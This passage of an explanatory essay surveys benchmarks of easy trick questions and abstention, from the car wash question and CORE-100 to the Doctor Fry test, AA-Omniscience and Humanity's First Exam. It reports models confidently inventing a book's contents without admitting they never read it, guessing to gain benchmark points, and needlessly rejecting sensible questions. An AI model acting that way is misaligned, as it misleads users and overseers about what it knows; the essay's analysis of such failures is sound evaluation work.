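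Li and colleagues had people check the pairs before any model answered them. Five raters judged each version without seeing its partner, and at least four had to agree on the action. Two other people then had to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 made it into the set. Judging by the scenario numbers, the car wash question was not among them, because it failed the check even after a rewrite. They don't say which criterion it failed, so its exclusion is weak evidence that the question is ambiguous, but it shows that a famous question is not necessarily a good test item.

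Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. The second and third columns of the table give the share of answers that chose the constrained action. The last column gives that share for the 16 scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination. Selectivity is calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity (points) | Object must be there |
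|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 80 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 71 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 65 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 | 28% |
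| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 | n/a |

All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed constraints that were. Scoring only the questions with a constraint would therefore have made every model look better and changed their ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it ranks fourth on selectivity because it acted as if there were one in 18% of the cases without one. Including those cases moves DeepSeek R1 up from fifth to second and GPT-5.4 down from seventh to ninth.

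Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the human raters, but the human figure is probably too high because it excludes scenarios on which those same raters disagreed.

Selectivity counts the two kinds of error equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives 50 meters to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to the car wash without the car has to go back for it. A user who cares mainly about the second kind of mistake could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to the two DeepSeek models ranked above it. The paired scores add the information needed to make that choice.

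Pairs can also reveal mistakes by the grader. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the answers with notes that described the constraint. Because the notes were the same for both versions of a scenario, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint. Without the notes, it agreed with a simple program on all 480 answers. Many benchmarks use a model as grader, and a model that is told what a question is supposed to test may grade for it even where it doesn't apply.

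### Prompts that seem to fix the failure

Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. The program had answered "drive" when other systems answered "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of its instructions caused this. In the first study, the car wash was 100 meters away, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions.

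With no instructions, the model never answered correctly. It was right 6 times out of 20 when the prompt said that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. It was right 17 times when the prompt instead told it to work through the situation, task, action and result, a method job applicants learn for interviews. With both prompts combined it was right 19 times, and with more background added, all 20.

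The method supplied no new facts about the car. Jo found that in all 17 successes the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described the task in terms of the person. Once the text mentions moving the car, "drive" is the natural continuation. When the model failed under the bare prompt, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. That is a leading question, but the model could hardly have corrected itself so often unless it had already learned that the car had to be there. Its training data may nonetheless rarely state this fact, because of the reporting bias described earlier.

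A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all 100 runs with the same ten-line prompt. With the same method inside InterviewMate's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines, the model passed 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before its reasoning. In one manual test, the response began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the steps, stated that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

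This explanation is plausible but doesn't cover all the results. With the first profile, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model hadn't simply reached the right conclusion too late. The long prompt also told the model to play a job applicant, which may have had its own effect. And Jo did not try Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so the newer model might have passed all 100 runs without the method. The safest conclusion is that a prompt that works perfectly alone can fail inside a real product, so developers need to test it there.

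Jo tested only the version in which driving is right. A prompt that made the model say "drive" to everything would also pass 100 out of 100 runs. The results show a hint of this problem, since four of the six "drive" answers under the long prompt did not mention that the car had to be there.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts on both versions of every CORE-100 scenario. They asked models to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal down into steps or resources. In 12 comparisons across four models, the only statistically reliable improvement was a 4-point gain for DeepSeek R1 when it was asked to break down the goal.

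The list-of-conditions prompt shows how a fix can look better than it is. On HOB, it raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs from 66% to 75%. On CORE-100, it barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy where a constraint applied, but made the model choose the constrained action more often where none did, so its selectivity fell by 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the prompt appeared to help on HOB overall, but the model's score on the questions with a constraint fell from 67% to 57%.

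Another prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent place or resource in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that applied a constraint missing from the question rose by 31 percentage points, and its selectivity fell from 84 to about 53 points. Its accuracy on questions that did have the constraint barely changed, so an ordinary test with only those questions would have missed the drop in selectivity.

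These results don't refute Jo's, because Li and colleagues did not test the interview method or the same models. Their four models already chose the right action at least 87% of the time when a constraint applied, so they had less room to improve than Jo's model, which started at zero. But their results do show that a higher score on the failed question doesn't prove a prompt fixed the problem. Davis found something similar in 2020, when a prompt that helped GPT-3 reject nonsense questions also made it reject sensible ones.

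### Errands that cannot succeed

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, a study from July 2026, looked at requests with an impossible plan hidden among practical details. Its 1,145 items include plans to carry water in a slotted spoon, to put gasoline in an electric car and to pay with a photograph of banknotes. The items contain about six numbers on average, such as prices and times, which can lead a model to start calculating. A model passes if it points out that the plan can't work and doesn't carry on as if it could.

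The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this on 54.8% of the items, and eight of the models stayed below 30%. Models did worse when there were more distracting figures. They often identified the problem but continued anyway. For example, GLM-5.1 identified the impossibility early but still went along with the plan in 44% of its answers.

These percentages are less alarming than they would be for ordinary requests, because the researchers chose items that models had failed. They tried the drafts on four strong models in turn, rewrote any draft that a model handled correctly, and favored the versions that produced the worst failures. All four models were also among the 12 in the final test. The researchers state that the benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how common they are in everyday use.

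The researchers also tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took cases where four of the models had detected the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the models had already detected a problem in those cases. The experiment left out the more interesting cases, in which a model never raised any objection.

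Simple warnings in the prompt raised the scores substantially. But every item in the benchmark has an impossible premise, so the results can't show whether the warnings would also make a model reject plans that work. A paired version that replaces the slotted spoon with an ordinary bucket could test this.

### Earlier experiments with families and school mathematics

Researchers had used variations of a simple question before the car wash question became famous. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem that gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. Changing the numbers shouldn't make the problem harder.

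OpenAI's GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Each version was run 60 times, so chance can't explain the difference. A critic who had posted the second version and a defender who had posted the first could each have repeated their own test many times and kept getting the same result. GPT-4's average across versions and prompts was 48%, far from its accuracy on either version.

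Control questions narrowed down the cause. One gave the same information and asked how many girls there were in total, which requires the same addition and has the same answer. Models that failed the original mostly did well on it, so they could read the text, recognize that Alice was a girl and add one. But they couldn't reliably apply this from the brother's point of view.

The journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), adds evidence about contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem became public, and solved it nearly every time. Its accuracy collapsed on a closely related problem with both Alice and Bob, which was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on examples of the original problem and got the same pattern. This shows that such training is enough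 to produce a misleading pass, though it doesn't prove that Claude's training data contained the problem.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the benchmark of school mathematics templates, used a similar method on a larger scale. It tested 25 models on 50 new versions of each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular problem set. The models generally scored lower on the new versions, and the paper concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning abilities.

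That conclusion has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. After adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. Some of the models still affected seemed to mix up which number belonged to what, while others seemed to make arithmetic errors.

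A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, but 25 models dropping together is weaker evidence than it may seem because they all answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model's score would drop. Nezhurina and colleagues also pointed out that strong models such as GPT-4o handled the changed problems well. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic and the ten extra words in HOB could likewise make one version harder than the other. CORE-100 strictly limits what may change between two versions, which helps avoid this problem.

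### Newer models and ordinary use

Newer models have generally improved on these questions, though not evenly. DeepSeek R1 averaged 59% on a version of the Alice problem about friends, and its accuracy still varied a lot with the numbers in the problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% across several versions with little variation, though Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out that the training data contained similar problems. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time on CORE-100's questions about where an object has to be, while GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. When the errand was to have new tires put on a car at a shop across the street, the ten models tested recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. The results for these ten may not apply to the stronger models released since.

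The original question is no longer much use for tracking this progress. In a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models chose "walk" and 12 chose "drive", but such polls include old and small models. In another Opper poll, all six models chose "drive". Sonar Pro's explanation included the claim that most AI models fail the "car wash test", so the model evidently had access to reports of the test. The gift card version would still expose a model that had only learned to answer "drive".

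None of these experiments shows how often people ask such questions. Li and colleagues chose their scenarios to cover every type of requirement, so the 16 in which an object has to be somewhere don't reflect how often such errands come up in conversation. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time on those 16 and every time on the other 84, which gives the 92% in the table. The same model would have scored about 74% if half the questions had been about where an object has to be, and above 99% if only one in a hundred had been. Finding out which figure is closest to a user's experience would require counting these questions in a random sample of real conversations.

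## Questions whose right answer is "I don't know"

A model can work out the answer to the car wash question from what it already knows. Some testers instead ask for a missing fact, which is information the model cannot have. The model should then abstain, which means declining to answer or saying it doesn't know.

### The Doctor Fry test

The Doctor Fry test comes from a 2026 forum post whose author wanted a book that no AI system had read. He chose *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's biography of a headmaster of Berkhamsted School who later became Dean of Lincoln, because it was rare and apparently never digitized.

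Questions about Fry himself proved too easy, because models answered them well from scattered information online, so he asked about the book instead. He told the model that he was reading it and had just finished the chapter on Fry's time at Durham, then asked for its opinion of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

He gave this prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at reasoning settings from "Light" to "Extra High" and got similar answers. At the highest setting, the model called Winterbottom's assessment "slightly generous" and cited an online school register that lists Fry in the cricket team in 1869 and 1870. It attributed the exaggeration to Winterbottom's admiration for Fry and his wish to show him as energetic and physically confident. According to the author, the model got almost nothing right about what Winterbottom wrote. It did not mention at any setting that it had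 no access to the book.

The author faults the model more for not admitting that it didn't know than for answering wrongly, since no system can know everything. If the model had said it hadn't seen the book, readers could have discounted the rest of the answer, but a confident literary judgment gives them no reason to. The real details from the school register probably make this worse, because they make the invented part look researched. The author remarks that a toddler might say "I don't know", stare blankly or make up something unconvincing, and that any of these would be less misleading.

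He then repeated the test and asked for "epistemic humility" and no unsubstantiated claims. The model admitted only at the low setting that it couldn't access the text. At the other settings, it gave similar answers and described its conclusions as "cautious" or "tentative". Those words suggest that the model had weak evidence about Winterbottom's description, but it had not seen the description at all.

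### Problems with the design

The post reports results for one prompt, one book and one model. It doesn't mention running any setting more than once, so the single admission at the low setting may be due to chance. The same failure at every setting is unlikely to be due to chance, but it shows little about other books.

The prompt also presupposes that the model has read the book, and a person asked "What do you make of it?" may bluff too. The presupposition is realistic, because people do talk this way about a book they are reading. Like the short distance in the car wash question, it belongs in a test of whether the model points out the problem without being asked. A tester who wants to know whether the model can recognize the problem should ask it directly instead.

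A direct question would also help determine whether the model is unable to tell what it doesn't know, or is aware of its limits but trained to conceal them. The author leaves both possibilities open and doubts that the difference matters much in practice, since users get a confident but unreliable answer either way. It matters more to developers, who would have to fix a different problem in each case.

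The author has not revealed what Winterbottom wrote, because he hopes to use the test on future models, so readers without one of the 2,000 copies have to take his word that the answers were wrong. He published all the responses, so readers can check the more important failure themselves. As with other published questions, though, a convincing retest would need new material, in this case other books.

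The test also lacks a control, such as the same question about a biography whose full text is online. Without one, a model that claimed to have no access to any book would pass, even though it would be useless to someone with a question about *Middlemarch*.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Some researchers blame this kind of bluffing on the way people grade models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Adam Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

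Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns early training, when a model learns to imitate text. A model can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for facts like this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect the model to give plausible but false answers, called hallucinations, to at least 20% of birthday questions.

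Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

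p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is zero when the model's confidence, p, equals the threshold, t, and positive only when p is higher. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

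Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions in 100. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses with a 25% chance of success, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Their scores depend on the penalty:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
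| 3 | 75% | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −200 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the guesser wins by 10 points despite giving 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its rubric a fair answer containing a hallucination might still score higher. They therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. Adding another specialized hallucination test would leave developers with the same incentive on all the other benchmarks.

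The arithmetic shows that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of the problem that incentive causes. Developers don't grade opinions about biographies as right or wrong, so guessing could explain the Fry result only if the habit carried over from other questions, which is plausible. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search fails. GPT-5.6 Sol was in roughly this position after it found the school register but not the book.

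### More reasoning, less abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a much larger scale, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out necessary information. In one, a dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the model is asked for the dose without being told the dog's weight. The researchers also made some of the unanswerable questions themselves by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

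The main score is how often the model abstains on questions where it should. Asking for the missing information or pointing out the false premise counts as abstaining. A small Llama model judged the responses, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labeled. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so it can detect a model that abstains too often.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Size made almost no difference to the scores of Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

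The researchers found that two models trained to reason were worse at abstaining than the models they were built from, with abstention 24% lower on average. The drop also occurred on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most. When the researchers let one of the reasoning models write longer chains of thought, it got more of the answerable questions right but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often. It sometimes invented information missing from a question and then solved the resulting problem. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

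The chains of thought often contained doubts that didn't appear in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain. Both findings fit the Fry author's second explanation better than his first, at least in part. The information can be present in the model without reaching the user. The models may never have learned to act on it, though, so the findings don't show that training taught them to hide it.

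The Fry question is one with missing context, because the model could have answered it if the user had pasted in the chapter. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through successive stages of training and found that early stages improved abstention on most types of question but reduced it on those with missing context.

AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its finding about reasoning comes mainly from two modest open-weight models, so it is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

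### Knowledge and guessing in newer models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Unlike the questions in AbstentionBench, they all have answers, but no model knows all of them. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident.

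One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A model can also say that it isn't certain. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a correct one gains, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A separate hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't get right.

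In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining, so such a program would have come fourth. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining 81% of the time, which put its score at about −10.

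Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores understate the improvement because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Memorization of the public questions doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

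The leading models reach these scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 means it must answer about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its net score implies that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Ordinary grading would put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead, but on these figures Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

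A low hallucination rate can also come with fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it must answer fewer than half the questions correctly. It may suit someone who can look up the missing facts better than someone who wants as many answers as possible.

The incentive to guess cannot fully explain these differences. All the leading developers compete on much the same benchmarks, yet some have produced models that seldom guess. Grading is also beginning to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) now weights avoiding hallucinations at 5% of its general index of model ability, and accuracy on the same questions at another 10%.

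### Questions that make no sense

Nonsense questions call for a different kind of abstention, because a good answer explains that there is nothing to know. Hofstadter's questions about the Golden Gate Bridge were an early example. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench uses less obvious nonsense, written in professional language. Kew's *Can your AI model smell bullsh1t?* describes the benchmark's 100 questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics, which use 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong.

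Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grade each response. They judge whether it clearly rejects the nonsense in the question, partly challenges it while still engaging with the question, or accepts it. According to Arena, which compares AI models, the three agree about 80% of the time.

The project's page, *BullshitBench v2*, reports results from May 2026 for the chat version of GPT-5.5. The model clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On an earlier set of 55 general questions, it also accepted 27, or nearly half. How often a model accepts nonsense therefore depends heavily on which nonsense questions the tester writes.

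How often a model rejects nonsense questions depends partly on its developer. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models generally accepted at least half of the nonsense prompts until late 2025, when new Claude models began to push back on more than 70% of them.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* analyzes 8,000 responses and argues that the benchmark mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a blunt style of refusal. GPT-5.5, for example, raised some objection to 73 of the 100 questions but clearly rejected only 34. Whether a partial challenge is good enough depends on whether the user would notice it before acting on the rest of the answer.

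All the questions are nonsense, so a model that also rejected sensible questions, as GPT-3 did with some prompts, would lose no marks.

### Agreement and disagreement with the Fry result

Larger tests make the Fry result believable for the model that produced it. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience but had a higher hallucination rate. A model that has become more willing to guess at facts might well guess at a book's contents too.

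The author's broader complaint that AI systems have "a powerful reluctance" to say "I don't know" no longer applies equally to all the leading models. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 are both among the best at the task overall, but they differ greatly in how often they guess. OpenAI has also released newer models since the test. A user would learn more about how one of these models behaves from its own hallucination rate than from GPT-5.6 Sol's answer about cricket.

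The evidence on whether prompting helps is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructions describing the situations in which a model should abstain increased abstention without making it much less precise. The Fry author's request for humility had little effect, but it was vaguer and didn't mention missing texts, so a prompt such as "Tell me first whether you have the text of this book" might have worked better. However, the models in AA-Omniscience also get clear instructions to abstain when unsure, and some still guess most of the time.

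With the original prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol failed at every reasoning setting. With the added request, it admitted only once that it didn't know, at a low setting. That is consistent with AbstentionBench's findings, but one answer is too little evidence to compare the settings.

The Fry test also covers a situation that the larger tests leave out. Models have no search tools in AA-Omniscience, and BullshitBench's questions are about things that don't exist. In the Fry test, GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web, found real information about a real book, and wrote as though it had read the book. A model with a low hallucination rate without search could still make this mistake. To measure how often models make it, a tester could ask about several hundred books, half available online in full and half only through reviews and catalog entries, and count both false claims of access and needless refusals.

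## Benchmarks made of easy questions

Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of both methods by collecting hundreds of questions that are easy for people and hard for models, then scoring every model on the whole set. This kind of benchmark gives an average score instead of a screenshot of one answer, but the researchers still choose the questions with models' mistakes in mind.

### SimpleBench and its nine people

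SimpleBench has just over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording. Each has six options, and all but ten questions are private. Philip, the benchmark's author, wrote in *Simple Bench*, an early description from 2024, that English speakers, even "smart highschoolers", could score 90% or more, while leading models got less than 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the table with 76.4%, and Claude Fable later reached 81.9%.

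The headline on the benchmark's website used to read "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". By November 21, 2026, the team had crossed out the words "Still Surpasses", along with a claim further down that people outperformed every model tested. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reproduces the September 8 leaderboard, which has the highest scores on record. Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro second with 86.5%, both above the human average of 83.7%.

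That average comes from nine volunteers who answered about 25 questions each, or roughly one human answer per question. If all nine were equally good at the test, the 95% interval for their success rate would be about 78% to 88%. The real uncertainty is larger because people differ in ability. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the average score of people like them would be about 76% to 91%. Ten points is a modest guess, since luck alone would produce about 7 on a test of 25 questions.

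A sample of nine people was enough to show that people were ahead of o1-preview, which trailed them by 42 points. It was barely enough to show the same for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and it can't show whether Claude Fable 5.1 is better or worse than the average person. The team was right to cross out its claim, but would not have been justified in claiming the opposite. The leaderboard also lists a highest human score of 95.4%, well above any model. Nobody can get exactly 95.4% on 25 questions, so it is unclear which test that score comes from.

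The volunteers were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. They had pen and paper and about three minutes per question, and the team warned them to expect traps. Models get a hint too, since the standard prompt quoted in Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* tells them to reason step by step and describes them as always picking "the most realistic answer". So neither score shows how often people or models fall for a trick they have no reason to expect, which the car wash question tests.

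SimpleBench averages five runs per question, so its score is a form of pass@1. A model that scores 86.6% might miss the same 27 questions every time or a different 27 on each run.

### How Google DeepMind chose its questions

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, measures this difference directly. To build it, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected posts from X and Reddit that showed models making elementary mistakes, then added items from public lists of failures and from school-level tests. They sorted the resulting 500 prompts into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a rule for manipulating symbols.

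They then wrote new questions, called seeds, to avoid any that might have appeared in models' training data. Each seed had to test a single skill and meet three "virality criteria": it had to be easy to explain, solvable by anyone with common sense or normal perception, and simple enough that a leading model's failure would look absurd. The researchers ran each seed four times on each of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two versions of Gemini 3.1) and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. In all, 321 seeds met these conditions.

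The final test has 136 families of four prompts, 544 in total. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). At least three of four human raters had answered each seed correctly. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

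The virality criteria come close to a working definition of a gotcha question. Unlike in a viral post, all the models then answered each of the same 544 prompts several times.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model answers correctly on all 16 attempts, four at each of the four prompts.

Eighteen models took the test without web search or code execution. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single runs, and in every family they got the right answer within four attempts. On the strict measure, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%. The lowest of the 18 scores was 18.6%.

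Strict scoring lowers every model's result, and the effect of a small error rate grows quickly with the number of answers required. If errors were independent, the chances of a perfect sequence would be:

| Chance that each answer is right | All 16 right | All 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 96% | 52% | 13% |
| 97.8% | 70% | 33% |
| 99% | 85% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single runs. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about 70% of the families. It completed 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few of them. If the 2.2% of answers that were wrong all fell in the 7.6% of families it failed, then roughly 29% of the answers in a failed family were wrong on average, or between four and five of the 16. One variation that the model got wrong every time would account for four of these, but scattered mistakes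 could produce the same total.

The strict score is easy to misread. The best model failed roughly one in thirteen question families, each with four questions asked four times, but only about one in 45 of its individual answers was wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes the first figure as the share of easy questions, rather than families, that trip up the model on repeated tries. *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news item, correctly states in its headline that none of the 18 models was right every time. But a perfect result takes 136 × 16, or 2,176, correct answers, and a model that made one independent error per 1,000 answers would have only an 11% chance of achieving it.

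The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the comparable figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 97.8%, not 92.4%. A person who made independent mistakes at the raters' rate would get 16 answers right in a row only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who has understood one version of a question will usually understand the next. But "easy for people" here means that most people get the question right, and requiring 16 correct answers out of 16 is a stricter standard.

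Strict scoring has the practical advantage of still distinguishing the top models when the test is nearly saturated on single runs. The top five models are within about two points of each other on single runs but span 12 points on the strict measure. With only 136 families, small differences remain uncertain. A simple estimate of the 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's score is about 88% to 97%. Kelly and colleagues calculated their own intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families at random. This avoids treating four similar prompts as independent evidence, the mistake that Qiu's study of school mathematics templates warned about.

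### Pictures and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

Part of the reason is that 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image, while the other 228 are text only. If the prompts with an image produced at least 73% of the errors, their error rate was at least about twice that of the text-only prompts. That is a real weakness, but a smaller one than a reader might infer from the 73% figure alone.

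Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This may be because a chain of thought can only work with what the model has already taken from the image. If the model has registered only five of six mugs, it can recount them and still get five. With a text question, the full wording remains available, so further steps can pick up a condition the model missed at first. This fits Hay's observation that models failing the car wash question were typically small or had reasoning switched off.

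It also limits what the overall score shows about the best-known gotcha questions. Only four of the 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning, the skill closest to the car wash question, and two test causal reasoning. A model could notice every unstated requirement and still score badly because it miscounts objects, while one that reads pictures perfectly could still get the car wash question wrong. The results for each skill are more useful than the total for studying one kind of failure, although four families are too few to measure a skill precisely.

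### What the filter does to the failure rate

Humanity's First Exam includes only questions that some model had already failed, so its failure rate is higher than the rate for easy questions in general. The size of the gap depends on how many easy questions models never get wrong.

Suppose researchers write 1,000 easy questions, and every model fails each of 900 questions once in 1,000 runs and each of the other 100 once in five runs. A model will then get about 2% of the whole collection wrong. If the researchers run each question twenty times and keep only those with at least one failure, they will keep about 99 of the 100 questions that models fail more often, but only about 18 of the other 900. The same model will get about 17% of these 117 questions wrong, eight times its error rate on the whole collection.

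Two things weaken the effect of the filtering. Some questions got in because of one unlucky answer in 20, and models will do better on those when they try again. The leading models on the test are also newer than the five used for filtering, and may no longer have some of the weaknesses that the seeds were chosen to expose. The 2% to 4% error rate of the top five models could therefore be well above or fairly close to their rate on unfiltered easy questions. Readers can't tell which unless the researchers publish results for the seeds that no model failed.

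The choice of filtering models can also affect the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A weakness specific to Google's models had eight chances to add a question to the test, compared with four for a weakness specific to OpenAI's. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this choice puts Google and Anthropic at a disadvantage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol took the first two places, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon. The effect may be small, but it is a reason for caution about reports that emphasize Google losing on its own test.

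Filtering still makes sense because a question that every model always answers correctly adds nothing to a comparison, and running it hundreds of times costs money. A filtered test is an efficient way to find weaknesses and check whether the next model still has them.

### The same filter on expert questions

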